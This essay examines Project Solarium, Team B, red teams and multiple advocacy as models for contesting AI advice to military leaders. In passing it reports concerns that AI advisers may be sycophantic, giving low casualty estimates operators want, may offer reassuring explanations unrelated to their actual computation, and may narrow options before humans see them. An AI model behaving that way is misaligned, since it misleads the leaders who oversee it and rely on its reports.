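# Project Solarium, Team B and red teams as models for contesting AI advice

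## What it means to set advisers against each other

Leaders often act on advice that they cannot check. A president choosing between war plans has not read the intercepts behind them or worked through the logistics, and usually knows less about warfare than anyone else in the briefing room. One long-standing remedy is to organise disagreement among the advisers, either by putting the same question to a second team or by having someone attack the advice before the leader acts on it. President Eisenhower did this in Project Solarium (1953), when teams of officials argued rival strategies towards the Soviet Union before him. The director of the CIA allowed it in the Team B review (1976), when outside experts wrote their own assessment of Soviet strategic aims alongside the agency's. Several intelligence services keep permanent staffs for this purpose, and psychologists have run experiments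 on whether organised dissent improves a group's decisions.

Armed forces now take advice from AI systems as well. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes tools already in operational use that analyse intelligence, generate target recommendations and give commanders ranked courses of action. Such a system may process far more of the evidence on a military question than the civilian who has to answer it could. It is an open question whether the old remedy carries over, so that a second AI system, set to compete with the first or to find fault with it, would help her scrutinise the advice.

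### The leader's problem

Suppose a neighbouring state is massing troops near the border. The leader's primary adviser, the one whose advice she would follow if nobody contested it, is an AI system. It has processed the satellite images, intercepted messages and rail traffic, and it assesses that the neighbour is holding an exercise. She must decide today whether to mobilise. She will be held responsible for the result, and she cannot redo the analysis.

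Even a good assessment of the threat does not settle the decision, which also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability of an attack, M the loss from mobilising for nothing, and U the extra loss if an attack comes while the army is still in barracks. Leaving aside the chance that mobilising itself provokes the neighbour, she does better on average to mobilise whenever p is above M / (M + U). If U is nine times M, that threshold is 10 per cent. An adviser who puts the chance of attack at 15 per cent can reasonably call the build-up an exercise, but on that estimate she should still mobilise.

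The leader's job is to weigh M against U, and the adviser's is to estimate p, which she cannot check. A rival adviser might help by answering the same question or criticising the primary adviser's answer, leaving the leader to judge between them. The rival can be a second person, team or AI system. If the rival's argument raises her estimate of p from 15 per cent to 40, it does not change what she does, however good it is. If it lowers her estimate to 5 per cent, she keeps the army in barracks.

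### The unequal dialogue

Civilians have long had this problem with generals. Eliot Cohen, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, wrote an influential account of how to handle it in *Supreme Command* (2002), a book about Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion as war leaders. He argued against what he called the "normal" theory of civil-military relations, in which politicians set the objectives and then give the soldiers a free hand. *It is Always Right to Probe* (Garrity, 2002), a review of the book, recounts that the four leaders, by contrast, learned enough detail to ask their officers hard and uncomfortable questions, did not dictate the answers, and promoted men who disagreed with them. Cohen calls this the unequal dialogue. *The Unequal Professional Dialogue* (Connelly, 2010) describes it as a conversation that has to be candid, sometimes offensively blunt,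 and that always rests on the political leader's final authority.

In Cohen's reading, Vietnam went wrong because Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, asked the wrong questions. They did not test the military's strategy of attrition against events in the field. According to Garrity, they also did not cross-examine their subordinates or make them debate other professionals who disagreed.

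None of this requires the civilian to know more than the general, but it does require informative answers to hard questions, and those are harder to get from an AI system. Hill, a professor at the US Army War College, and Blair, a serving officer, explain why in *Alien Oracles* (2025). Systems that learn by playing against themselves can find strategies that no human tradition contains, and the more original the strategy, the harder a commander will find it to follow. Hill and Blair's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol, which human masters first took for a mistake but which proved pivotal. If the commander asks for reasons, the system can generate a plausible and reassuring account that bears little resemblance to the computation behind the recommendation, and in wartime he has no time to tell a faithful explanation from an invented one.

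Go is an easier case, though, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, so engineers could establish over many games that AlphaGo's strange moves were good. Nobody can replay the border crisis repeatedly to test the advice. Go shows that opaque advice can be excellent, but that doesn't help decide whether this particular piece of advice is.

A general's explanation may be a rationalisation too, but the leader can also consider his record, his standing among colleagues, what he stands to lose, and whether he wavers when she presses him. Hill and Blair describe how William Tecumseh Sherman thought Ulysses Grant's plan for Vicksburg reckless in 1863 but carried out his part because he knew and trusted Grant. Pressing an AI system may even make things worse. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list sycophancy among the likely failures, meaning output that fits what the operator wants to hear, such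 as a low estimate of civilian casualties when an accurate one would get in the way of the mission. If the system has that tendency, the leader's doubts may change its answer without any new evidence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also argue that these tools shape the options before the human sees them. The leader would still make the final decision, but from options the system had already narrowed.

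One part of the unequal dialogue, making one professional argue with another, does not depend on knowing what an adviser is thinking. Clemenceau had two able generals he could play against each other, Foch, who leaned to the offensive, and Pétain, who leaned to the defensive. Hill and Blair propose something similar for machines, with several AI systems built by separate teams analysing the same problem. A recommendation would reach the commander only if the systems converged on it, and disagreement would prompt human scrutiny. They take the model from field artillery, where a mission goes ahead only if independent calculations of the firing data match. A match is good evidence in gunnery because ballistics is well understood. But two AI systems that learned from similar data may share errors, in which case their agreement that something is an exercise is weak evidence that it is one.

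### Five ways of organising disagreement

*The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (George, 1972) offered the most ambitious scheme for setting advisers against each other. Simpler schemes are easier to explain, so they come first.

Competitive analysis means having two or more teams answer the same question separately so that a leader can compare their answers. Team B is the usual example. If an AI system estimated the chance of an attack at the border, a second system or a human staff would make its own estimate without seeing the first. Neither team has to criticise the other, and the leader learns mainly from how their answers differ.

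A red team is a group whose job is to attack a plan or judgment made by others, or to argue as the adversary would. In the border case, its members might play the neighbour's general staff and work out what they would need in place before invading, such as fuel, field hospitals and bridging equipment. If those things have arrived, the "exercise" explanation looks weaker. A red team need not produce its own estimate, so a leader who hears only its attack may learn that the advice has weaknesses but not what to believe instead.

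A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view whether or not he believes the case he makes. Pfiffner (2005) recalls in *Presidential Decision Making* that the psychologist Irving Janis suggested giving one adviser this part to counter groupthink, his term for the way a close-knit group under pressure stops examining its own assumptions. George Ball, the under secretary of state, played the part in the Johnson administration's debates on Vietnam, though he really did oppose escalation. The notes to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* cite an account by James Thomson, a former official, of how the Johnson White House "domesticated" its devil's advocates. Once everyone regards a doubter as playing a part, they can hear him out politely and carry on, even if he is sincere. An AI system instructed to attack another system's advice is a devil's advocate from the start,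 and a leader may discount it for the same reason.

Sincere dissent is disagreement from someone who holds the opposing view. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey reportedly tried in February 1965 to prevent the bombing of North Vietnam. Townsend Hoopes, a former under secretary of the Air Force, wrote that the White House received Humphrey's views coldly and shut him out of the inner councils for some months, until he decided to rejoin the team. Sincere dissent is informative partly because people do not usually risk such exclusion for an argument they think is weak. That risk is also why leaders hear less sincere dissent than they need.

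Multiple advocacy is George's term for a managed process in which advisers with different views argue them before the leader on fair terms. The dissent is sincere, as Humphrey's was, but someone has made sure the dissenter is in the room and gets a fair hearing. The standard example is Eisenhower's decision in 1954 not to send American troops to Indochina. Eisenhower's method, in words Pfiffner quotes, was to get the responsible officials "with their different viewpoints in front of you, and listen to them debate". Pfiffner contrasts this with Johnson's handling of Vietnam in 1965, when Johnson narrowed the options and discouraged debate without quite ending it.

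### What multiple advocacy needs

George wanted the executive to deliberately organize disagreement among officials into a balanced debate. Officials fight over policy in any government, and without this the winner may simply be the one with the most staff or the best access to the president.

Every serious option needs an advocate, and the advocates need comparable resources. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* includes among these, in its notes, competence, access to the president and his trust, responsibility for carrying the policy out, allies in Congress or the press, and skill at bargaining and persuasion. Without this balance, an adviser may win because he argues well or because the president likes him, while a better-informed one loses. The mismatch could be severe if the primary adviser is an AI system, since three analysts with a week to work could not match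 a system that has processed every intercept. A second AI system might, which is the main attraction of using one, but the person judging between them would be as far behind as before.

The process also needs a neutral manager. George gave the job to the president's special assistant for national security affairs, as "custodian-manager", and said this person should not also be a policy adviser, a public spokesman, a guardian of the president's political interests or an implementer of past decisions. These roles are hard to keep separate. By one account, from a writer very critical of him, McGeorge Bundy favoured the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965 while he was also supposed to be protecting the president's options. Pfiffner describes a looser version of the role, the neutral or honest broker, who may give his own advice if he presents everyone else's faithfully. This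 version may be more practical, because people may pay little attention to requests from an official with no voice on policy. For AI advisers, the manager would be whoever chooses the systems, writes their instructions and decides what data each one receives. If the office that runs the primary adviser does all this for the rival too, the contest is not really neutral.

Advisers also need time to argue. Roger Hilsman, an earlier writer on foreign policy-making, had limited his own account to cases where there was no demand for speed. George saw that crises strain multiple advocacy just when a leader most needs a balanced hearing. AI systems could exchange arguments in seconds, but the leader still has to read them. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study using a simulated Taiwan crisis, in which leaders slowed down as they questioned the logic of AI recommendations. The authors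 count this as a drawback. In the border case it might be one, if the army needs two days to mobilise and she spends one of them listening, but making her slow down and question the advice might also be the purpose of setting advisers against each other.

The evidence that multiple advocacy works is favourable but limited. George drew it from decisions about whether the United States should commit itself, intervene or escalate, and he said that a broader base would be desirable. Thirty years later, he and Eric Stern concluded in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002) that such practices had helped to uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied them too unevenly for a clean evaluation. This conclusion deserves some caution because George invented multiple advocacy.

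### Telling whether a contest helped

For any of these devices the test is whether the contest helped the leader to decide better, and how anyone could tell.

The outcome is a poor guide to the quality of her decision. If she mobilises and no attack comes, she will not know whether the neighbour was only exercising or called off an attack when her reservists appeared. If she holds back and the attack comes, an estimate of 15 per cent may still have been right on the evidence. The notes to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* likewise distinguish the quality of a decision from its results, which also depend on later events that nobody could have foreseen.

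A lively debate can also rest on weak analysis. George judged that multiple advocacy on Indochina in 1954 had been unusually vigorous and effective, but that none of the participants had an adequate analytical basis for what they said. The one serious study, by Army chief of staff Matthew Ridgway, seems to have been formally submitted only after Eisenhower had decided, though the president may have known what it would say. Most people now think well of the decision, but it is hard to say how much credit the debate deserves, because nobody knows what Eisenhower would have done without it.

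The test requires that missing comparison. It must count both the help a rival gives by talking the leader out of a mistake and the harm of talking her out of a correct assessment, perhaps with an equally impressive argument. Experimenters can make the comparison directly by putting questions with known answers to many judges, some with a rival adviser and some without, as in recent work in which two AI systems debate before a judge who knows less than they do. But the questions are usually tidier than a border crisis, and the judges have little at stake. A historian studies decisions with real stakes, but each happened only once. She must instead look at what the leader believed before and after, whether the contest brought out evidence that the primary adviser had missed or left out, and whether archives that opened later support the judgment.

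## Project Solarium, 1953

Project Solarium took its name from a sunroom at the top of the White House, where President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, met a few advisers on 8 May 1953. Eisenhower had been in office for less than four months. *Advise the President* (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 2025) places the meeting after a speech in which he had called for an end to the Cold War, although he knew that the United States still had to defend itself against communist expansion. His predecessor, Harry Truman, had left him a policy of containment, which meant stopping Soviet expansion without attacking the Soviet Union. In the 1952 campaign the Republicans had promised something bolder, the "liberation" of countries under Soviet control.

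*Solarium at 70* (Hudson, 2023), a history of the exercise's reputation, draws on the memoirs of Robert Cutler, the president's special assistant for national security affairs. According to Cutler, Dulles sketched three possible policies towards the Soviet Union, and two other officials, Walter Bedell Smith and C. D. Jackson, then suggested that a separate task force should develop each one.

### Three cases for the president to hear

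Cutler wrote up the plan the next day in a memorandum, reprinted in *Project Solarium* (Smith, Clayton and Bray, 2025), a paper for the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford. A panel of about five people would spend a week or so drafting terms of reference. General James Doolittle, who had led the first bombing raid on Tokyo in 1942, chaired it. Each task force would then prepare its policy "in the same spirit that an advocate works up a case" for court. Cutler wanted the detail of a military campaign plan, including the forces and money needed, the likely casualties, the timetable, the effect on allies, what to do with any territory won, and what Congress would have to pass.

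Task Force A was assigned containment, which meant maintaining strong forces for years, helping allies build their strength, and exploiting Soviet weaknesses without materially raising the risk of general war. Task Force B was assigned a policy of completing a line around the Soviet bloc and making clear that general war would follow if Soviet or satellite armies crossed it. Task Force C was assigned rollback, which meant weakening the bloc from within by stirring up as much disruption and popular resistance as possible.

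No team was assigned a fourth course, an ultimatum to Moscow. Task Force B considered a similar option, preventive war while the United States still had a wide lead in atomic weapons, and rejected it. Leaving out the ultimatum was probably wise, but it meant that the people who framed the exercise had decided part of the question before Eisenhower heard any arguments.

The instructions gave the teams assumptions as well as policies. *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)* (Lay, 1953) provides summaries of the three cases, including what each team had to take as given. The containment team had to assume that time could work in favour of the free world, so that Soviet power would decline if the West stayed strong for long enough. The rollback team concluded from its own study that time was working against the United States. This was probably the most important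 disagreement in the exercise, and the containment team had received its answer in advance. Eisenhower would therefore learn what followed from believing that time was on his side, but would not get three independent judgments of whether it was.

Solarium was therefore closer to a trial, as Cutler's comparison suggests, than to competitive analysis, in which each team is free to reach whatever answer the evidence supports. A trial can be a good way to find out how strong the best case for each side is, but it depends heavily on the judge.

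### Choosing and preparing the teams

The planners proposed members suited to each team's task in a paper of May 1953, attached to Eisenhower's *Memorandum by the President to the Secretary of State* (1953). The containment team needed people who knew the record of American, allied and Soviet policy. The team working on the line needed people who understood communist reactions and American capabilities for general war, and the rollback team needed people with experience of "subversive planning".

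George Kennan, the diplomat who had formulated containment under Truman and whom Dulles had recently pushed out of the State Department, chaired the containment team. He was the planners' first choice, but the other two chairmen were not. The planners had suggested Philip Mosely, an academic expert on Russia, to lead the work on the line, and John J. McCloy to lead the work on rollback. Major General James McCormack of the Air Force replaced Mosely, who stayed on as a member, and Admiral Richard Conolly, from the reserve list, replaced McCloy. Paul Nitze, the main author of NSC 68, the Truman administration's expensive rearmament strategy, was on the proposed list for Kennan's team but not on the final one. Each team had seven members, most of them officers, diplomats and other officials.

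Smith and colleagues write that the chairmen personally believed in the policies they defended. This was certainly true of Kennan, but it is harder to say for Conolly, because the planners' list gives only his rank and service. Under the May 1953 paper, people were chosen for what they knew, whereas the organisers of Team B in 1976 wanted members who already held a particular view of the Soviet Union. Solarium therefore probably mixed sincere dissent with something closer to arguing an assigned case, and Eisenhower may not always have known which he was hearing.

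The teams worked under a cover story in the basement of the National War College in Washington. The planners suggested calling them a board of review on national security education, and arranged for experts from the departments to give evidence without learning what it was for. All three teams had the same documents and briefings, and they shared a small technical staff, including a colonel who advised on costs. According to State Department records, the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and defence policy, agreed to let the teams see the Joint Chiefs' views on what to do in Korea, although Eisenhower worried that the briefing would leak. Equal access to information made the contest fairer than most arguments inside a government, and the contest met several of the conditions that Alexander George later set for multiple advocacy.

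The timetable included two rehearsals in front of Doolittle's panel, one in mid-June and one about ten days later. After the first, the panel would tell each team what to change so that the finished presentations would be "of the type and substance desired". This must have made the presentations clearer, but it also gave one small group influence over all three arguments.

### Did the teams work in isolation?

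Smith and colleagues say the organisers told the task forces to work independently and kept the alternatives apart until the first run-through before the Council. They say this preserved the integrity of each analysis.

The documents of 1953 suggest a looser arrangement. The May plan provided for "frequent plenary sessions" in which the teams could exchange ideas and learn about one another's work. At least one took place, since the State Department's published document collection, *United States National Security Policy*, lists notes from a "First Plenary Session" on 26 June, almost three weeks before the briefing. Cutler reports in *Memorandum for the Record* that Eisenhower suggested the teams review their presentations together beforehand to avoid duplication. The staff summaries also contain many cross-references. McCormack's team said it could accept many of the other teams' recommendations,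 and Conolly's team proposed much the same policy for Japan as Kennan's. The staff who wrote the summaries might have added some of these links, but members of each team had approved the summaries.

The claim that the teams were isolated may still be partly right. The meeting of 26 June came late for a series of "frequent" sessions, and if it was the first, the teams may have spent their opening weeks mostly apart. After that, their instructions kept them different, rather than isolation.

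The Solarium teams had read the same papers, used the same costing adviser and talked to each other for weeks, so they may well have shared errors. This affects how much weight to give their agreement on one large question, the one Eisenhower cared about most.

### What the teams argued

Kennan's team thought the risk of general war was not high. It wanted the United States to keep its forces steady, regardless of Moscow's mood, and to take the political offensive. Its boldest proposal was a deal to reunify Germany. Foreign troops would leave, or withdraw into enclaves that their own countries could supply by sea, and the new German state could have armed forces but no weapons of mass destruction. The team hoped this would be the first major retreat of Soviet power from Eastern Europe. It also warned against letting Americans appear to be the side that wanted the Cold War to continue.

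McCormack's team first looked for a shorter line that would protect only the countries essential to American security. It could not find one that kept the overseas bases and kept large industrial resources out of Soviet hands, so it recommended a line along the existing borders of the Soviet bloc. The United States would announce publicly, ideally with a joint resolution of Congress, that any military advance across that line would start a general war. A minor border incident would not count, and if local communists seized power in a country on the Western side, the United States would choose its own response. The policy was attractive because it would rule out more limited wars like Korea. The obvious difficulty is that the Soviet leaders might not believe the United States would risk its cities over every country on the line, including those of little importance to it. The team predicted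 that they would most probably go on the defensive.

Conolly's team estimated that the Soviet Union could deal the United States a destructive blow within five years, and built its programme around that date. It called for a large expansion of covert operations, a blockade of China, and an attack by the Chinese Nationalists on the island of Hainan. It also proposed that the United States use atomic weapons in Korea if fighting resumed there. The team expected the allies to oppose all this, so it proposed to reveal the full plan to them only gradually, as it succeeded. It admitted that its plan carried a greater risk of general war than existing policy.

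The estimates of cost in Lay's summaries are hard to compare.

| Team | Cost it put on its course | What it expected in the longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Containment (Kennan) | About $40 billion a year or somewhat more, and above planned budgets during the build-up | No large saving until Soviet intentions had clearly changed for a long time, or the two sides had effectively regulated arms |
| A line (McCormack) | No figure | Spending steady rather than lower, with no limited wars to pay for |
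| Rollback (Conolly) | About $60 billion in the fiscal years 1954 and 1955, or up to $65 billion if fighting resumed in Korea | Below $45 billion by fiscal 1958, and much less once the Cold War was won |

The United States spent about $45 billion on defence in 1952, or 68 per cent of all federal spending, by Smith and colleagues' figures. If the totals cover the same things, Kennan's course offered at best a modest saving, and Conolly's would have cost a third more for at least two years. Conolly promised savings later, but they depended on winning, which was in dispute. McCormack claimed his course would be cheaper, but that depended on the threat working, since a policy that rules out fighting limited wars saves money only if nobody starts a limited war.

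None of the teams offered Eisenhower a cheap strategy or thought he needed one. Kennan's team had no doubt that the country could sustain the proposed programme for ten years or more, and recommended keeping taxes at their existing level or higher. McCormack's team wrote that the real limit on defence was what the economy could produce, not the danger of national bankruptcy. Conolly's team broadly agreed with Kennan's.

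Eisenhower believed that heavy spending over many years could damage the society it was meant to protect, but nobody was assigned to argue that case. The Treasury secretary and the budget director both attended the briefing, but neither had a team. The task forces may have been right about the economy, which carried large defence budgets for decades afterwards. But Eisenhower worried about government controls and lost liberty as well as solvency, and no costing adviser could tell him how much liberty was worth giving up.

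### The briefing and the refusal to merge

The three teams presented their cases on 16 July 1953. Eisenhower had set aside the whole day, starting at 8.30 am, with two hours for each team. He asked everyone to hold their questions until the end so that they wouldn't take time from later presentations, and he wanted as much time for questions as possible. The minutes list about sixty people, including the outgoing service chiefs and their successors.

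The State Department's *Minutes of the 155th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) contains little more than a list of names and decisions. Its editors found no full memorandum of the discussion, although the Council staff summarised the main points that the teams made in answer to questions. Most of what historians know about Eisenhower's reaction comes from a memorandum by Cutler, printed with the minutes. After the questions, the president told the teams that he had never attended a better or more persuasively presented staff job. He said that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one, and asked what the United States would do with Russia if it won. He reminded them that America's forward bases were on its allies' territory, so it had to persuade those allies to go along. He also warned that a government that demands more than a free people want to give,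 over a long period, can get it only through more and more controls, until the country becomes a "garrison state".

In a later, simpler account quoted by Smith and colleagues, William DeMarco of the Hoover Institution says Eisenhower quickly ruled out any policy that cost too much, that the allies would not support, or that raised the risk of general war. Cutler's list contains no such ruling, but anyone in the room could have seen that the remarks counted against the plan from Conolly's team, which failed on all three counts.

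Eisenhower also said the similarities between the presentations were more important than the differences. He asked the teams to hold a mass meeting, agree on the best features of the three and combine them into one policy. He also raised the idea of a censored version for congressional leaders.

After the president left, the teams refused. They told Cutler that they disagreed strongly, especially Kennan's team and Conolly's. They differed over what the Russians intended, and after six weeks together they knew that they could not agree. They could produce a "watered-down position", but it would not be a real agreement. Some of them were also tired and had other commitments. Conolly added that he would have to cut 90 per cent of his presentation before Congress could hear it. When Cutler reported this, the president "seemed very put out" and left him to resolve it.

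The teams agreed on more than their titles suggest. Kennan's and Conolly's teams both wanted Soviet control over Eastern Europe to shrink. McCormack's team presented its line, backed by a public warning of general war, as a support for existing policy rather than a replacement for it, so it could easily be combined with containment. Containment and rollback could not be reconciled, because Kennan's and Conolly's teams each thought the other's policy would increase the danger. Conolly's team held that the Soviet Union would not fall apart on its own and that the United States had to shake it apart. Kennan's team saw signs that the country was already changing and wanted to wait for that process once Soviet power had withdrawn to Russia's traditional borders.

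Cutler gave the job of merging the cases to people who had not argued them. The Council's staff wrote summaries, and a few members of each team checked them. The Council was to discuss the summaries on 30 July and then direct its Planning Board, a body of senior officials that Cutler oversaw, to draft recommendations with help from any team members still in Washington. Smith and colleagues praise the exercise for taking just over six weeks from inception to presidential decision, but the administration did not produce the new policy, NSC 162/2, until October.

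### What went into NSC 162/2

NSC 162/2 opens with the problem of meeting the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy or undermining the country's values and institutions. It calls for enough strength to deter Soviet aggression "at the lowest feasible cost". According to the text published by Teaching American History as *Statement of Policy by the National Security Council*, the Soviet Union already had enough bombs and aircraft to do serious damage to the United States using one-way flights, and it might soon be able to deal a crippling blow to American industry. The resulting strategy, which became known as the New Look, relied on nuclear weapons as a cheaper deterrent than large conventional forces.

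The journalist Charles Murphy, who described Solarium in *Fortune* magazine in 1956, thought the outcome combined the containment and line-drawing proposals. Glenn Snyder, a scholar who interviewed officials for a 1962 book, saw it as containment with a slight shift towards the line and nothing from rollback. Kennan, who had the largest stake in the answer of the three, wrote in his 1972 memoirs that the president had approved his team's concept, and enjoyed the thought of Dulles being saddled with it. Hudson notes that Kennan's version nevertheless became the standard one, and that John Lewis Gaddis, Kennan's biographer, found historians broadly agreed on it.

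These accounts all credit one team or another, and they miss how much Eisenhower contributed as judge. All three task forces had played down the central worry of NSC 162/2, that defence spending could itself do serious harm. Eisenhower had raised it on 16 July and did so repeatedly in Council meetings that autumn. He then had his staff write a policy around it, rather than simply choosing one team's brief.

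### Did the contest help him decide?

The historian Hal Brands thinks Eisenhower basically knew what he wanted before the exercise began, and considerable evidence supports this. Snyder judged that the president and his senior officials were "pretty much in favor" of containment with some modification. Smith and colleagues quote similar views from people who were there. Robert Bowie, who ran policy planning at the State Department, said that Eisenhower wanted his officials to hear him say how things were going to be. Andrew Goodpaster, a member of the rollback team who later became the president's staff secretary, thought one aim was to deepen senior advisers' understanding, since some had very limited experience in the field.

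If Brands is right, Solarium either failed to change Eisenhower's mind or was never a real attempt to. But a leader can gain from a contest that does not change his view. Advocates of rollback, who had some claim to be carrying out the Republican campaign promise, got two hours of the president's time and the resources to prepare their case properly, so when they lost they could not say that nobody had listened. Eisenhower also learned more about his own preferred policy. McCormack's team had looked hard for a smaller perimeter to defend and failed to find one, so Eisenhower knew that he could not save much by protecting fewer countries. Nothing in the record shows that he had known this already, though as a former commander of NATO he may well have guessed.

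Mike Gallagher, a former congressman who has promoted Solarium as a model, credits it with "productive dissent". The best evidence for his view comes from an ordinary Council meeting two months later. On 24 September the Council considered a paper on defending North America, and Cutler invited the agency heads who had entered objections to have "their day in court". The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 163d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) shows that the director of defence mobilisation, the attorney general and the acting head of civil defence all decided not to press their points. They may have been persuaded, as the mobilisation director told the Council he had been. Still, three objections disappeared within a few minutes in front of the president. In Solarium, Kennan, McCormack and Conolly had a duty to argue and did not give way even when Eisenhower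 asked them to.

It is less clear whether the dissent was productive. The exercise did nothing to resolve the teams' disagreement about Soviet intentions. Instead, the Planning Board wrote a policy that did not depend on Conolly being right. An intelligence estimate, or a list of events that would support one side or the other, might have helped Eisenhower more on that question than another two hours of advocacy.

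The political scientist Ionut Popescu judges that the resulting policy missed its aims on cost. American defence spending never fell below $40 billion a year while Eisenhower was president, which is close to what Kennan's team had forecast in 1953. If this counts as a failure, the policy was more at fault than the contest, because the advocates had warned Eisenhower about the cost. Others have complained that he worried too much about cost. Robert McNamara, as defence secretary in 1964, said that under Eisenhower the Treasury had set the size of the defence budget, and he called Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons "a bankrupt strategy".

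### How the reputation grew

Solarium is now well known as an example of good strategic planning, and Smith and colleagues suggest that it arguably helped to prevent nuclear war. Hudson shows that this admiration is recent. Eisenhower's administration hardly referred to the exercise again, his memoirs do not mention it, and nobody wrote the method down for later use. When he wanted outside advice on Soviet missiles and bombers, he used expert panels that worked quite differently. John F. Kennedy's staff thought Eisenhower's system of Council committees too formal and largely dismantled it.

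Murphy published an article about the project three years after the briefing, although Smith and colleagues write that neither the public nor Congress knew of it for decades. The article contained some errors, such as naming Doolittle as the leader of a task force. Snyder used the article and treated the exercise as a bureaucratic procedure in which Eisenhower barely figured.

In the late 1970s scholars gained access to the papers kept by Ann Whitman, Eisenhower's secretary, and found an engaged president where earlier writers had seen a passive one. After Vietnam and Watergate, his years in office also looked better than they had in 1961. When the government released the Solarium documents in the mid-1980s, historians were already looking for signs of a hidden strategist. Their new view of Eisenhower improved Solarium's reputation, and they then used Solarium as evidence for that view. The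 documents do support it, since they show him planning the day in detail and speaking with authority at the end. But the circular reasoning is a reason to trust Cutler's memorandum, which describes an irritated president and exhausted teams, more than the later accounts of a strategic masterclass.

Imitations have been rare. The best known is the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to find a strategy for defending the United States against cyberattack, and which Gallagher co-chaired. It borrowed the idea of having separate teams develop rival strategies. Like the original, it combined several approaches instead of choosing one, and in 2020 it recommended "layered cyber deterrence". But its commissioners could only make recommendations, while everyone who spoke on 16 July knew that Eisenhower had the authority to adopt what he heard.

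### A judge who had been a general

Eisenhower had commanded the Allied armies in western Europe in the Second World War and later NATO's forces. The National Park Service links his firm control over the armed forces to this career and to his belief that democracy and militarism were always at odds. He was also skeptical of technical claims. At the meeting of 24 September he asked Admiral Arthur Radford, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about a test at Seattle in which a B-52 bomber had far outdistanced an F-86 fighter. He doubted that fighters were much use against bombers that could fly so fast at 50,000 feet. Radford acknowledged that the doubt was valid and said that guided missiles could probably do the job.

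Eisenhower did not need a rival adviser to raise this. A president without his background might not have seen that the test mattered, or might have accepted a confident answer that avoided the point. Solarium required much of the same judgment. Its six hours of presentations on force levels, atomic strategy and covert warfare, with all questions held until late afternoon, suited a man who had spent his working life listening to staff briefings.

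Eisenhower's experience helped him less with the question that divided the teams most, which was whether Soviet rulers would mellow or press harder. Kennan, who had served as ambassador in Moscow, knew far more about this than he did, and other experts on Russia sat on the opposing teams. Eisenhower does not seem to have tried to settle it. The remarks Cutler wrote down are about what a global war would do even to the winner, how much taxpayers would bear, and whether the allies would follow. In the terms of the border crisis, he left the probability of an attack uncertain and concentrated on the harm each mistake would do.

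A civilian leader with no military background could do the same, whether her advisers were officers or rival AI systems. But she would find it hard to repeat the exchange about the bomber. A rival adviser would have to notice the test and raise it, and she would have to recognise, as Eisenhower could, whether the reply had answered the objection or conceded it.

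## Team B, 1976

In the Team B exercise, two groups of analysts worked separately on the same secret evidence, so it looks more like a proper test than Solarium does. But people who already disliked the official answer helped choose the challengers, and no one filled the role Eisenhower had in Solarium, where he heard all three cases himself and had the power to act on them.

The official answer came out each year in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the US intelligence agencies' joint written judgment. The Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA, issued it and was legally responsible for its contents, although the other agencies contributed and could record dissents. *Intentions and Capabilities* (Steury, 1996) reprints dozens of the estimates on Soviet nuclear forces. Kay Oliver, then the CIA's chief historian, writes in the foreword that some officials treated them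 as a bible and others as a battleground.

### The Board's complaint

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was a group of outsiders who advised the president on the quality of the intelligence he received. In 1975 its chairman was George Anderson, a retired admiral, and its members included the physicist Edward Teller, the inventor Edwin Land and the former Treasury secretary George Shultz.

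In June 1974 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1974) wrote to the president that it disagreed with a statement in the latest estimate of Soviet forces for intercontinental attack. On 8 August 1975 the members complained to President Ford in person. According to the record at the Ford Library (1975), John Foster, a physicist who had directed research at the Pentagon, told him that statements on almost every page of the 1974 estimate had stood out to them. Foster read out a passage on how unlikely a Soviet first strike was and called it misleading.

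The fullest official account of what followed is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). That August, Anderson proposed a "competitive analysis" to Ford. The CIA's *DCI Comments on NSC Staff and PFIAB Proposals* describes the first plan, in which an independent group would write its own estimate on only two technical subjects, the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the Soviet ability to hunt submarines, and would not assess Soviet aims.

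William Colby, the director, put the Board off by suggesting that it examine the estimate then in preparation before deciding what it wanted. The other agency heads unanimously supported him. In early December he sent Anderson a letter, preserved among the *Briefing Notes Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Conflict Through the Mid 1980s* (1975), disputing some of the Board's criticisms of the 1974 estimate. Two days later, three of his officials met eight Board members to go over the new estimate.

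The Board found weaknesses in that estimate too, and in April 1976 it proposed the experiment again, this time recommending that the director run it. By then Ford had replaced Colby with George Bush, who consented. Bush's deputy for estimates, George Carver, had settled the ground rules on 12 May with Robert Galvin, head of the Board's committee on the estimates, in Galvin's Chicago office. When Carver asked permission to send Galvin a draft of what he called "the PFIAB Treaty", from the Board's initials, Bush wrote on the note, "[L]et her fly!! OK." The State Department cites the note in its published records.

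Bush may have thought it easier to control an exercise from inside than to resist one from outside. The estimating system was also already changing. A board of senior generalists, many of them academics, had supervised the drafting of estimates for over twenty years until 1973, when individual National Intelligence Officers took over. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* treats Team B as one episode in how the agencies' production of estimates evolved from the Johnson to the Carter years.

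### Three panels and a mandate

Three outside panels started work in the summer of 1976. One studied the accuracy of Soviet intercontinental missiles, which mattered because only an accurate missile could destroy an American missile in a hardened silo. Another studied whether Soviet air defences could stop low-flying bombers. The third, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet strategic objectives. All three were B Teams, but "Team B" has come to mean Pipes's panel.

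The A side's paper was the annual estimate, which the agencies had begun before the panels existed and which covered far more ground than any panel's work. The two sides wrote separately, with only occasional contact, and confronted one another at three formal meetings after the panels had written first drafts.

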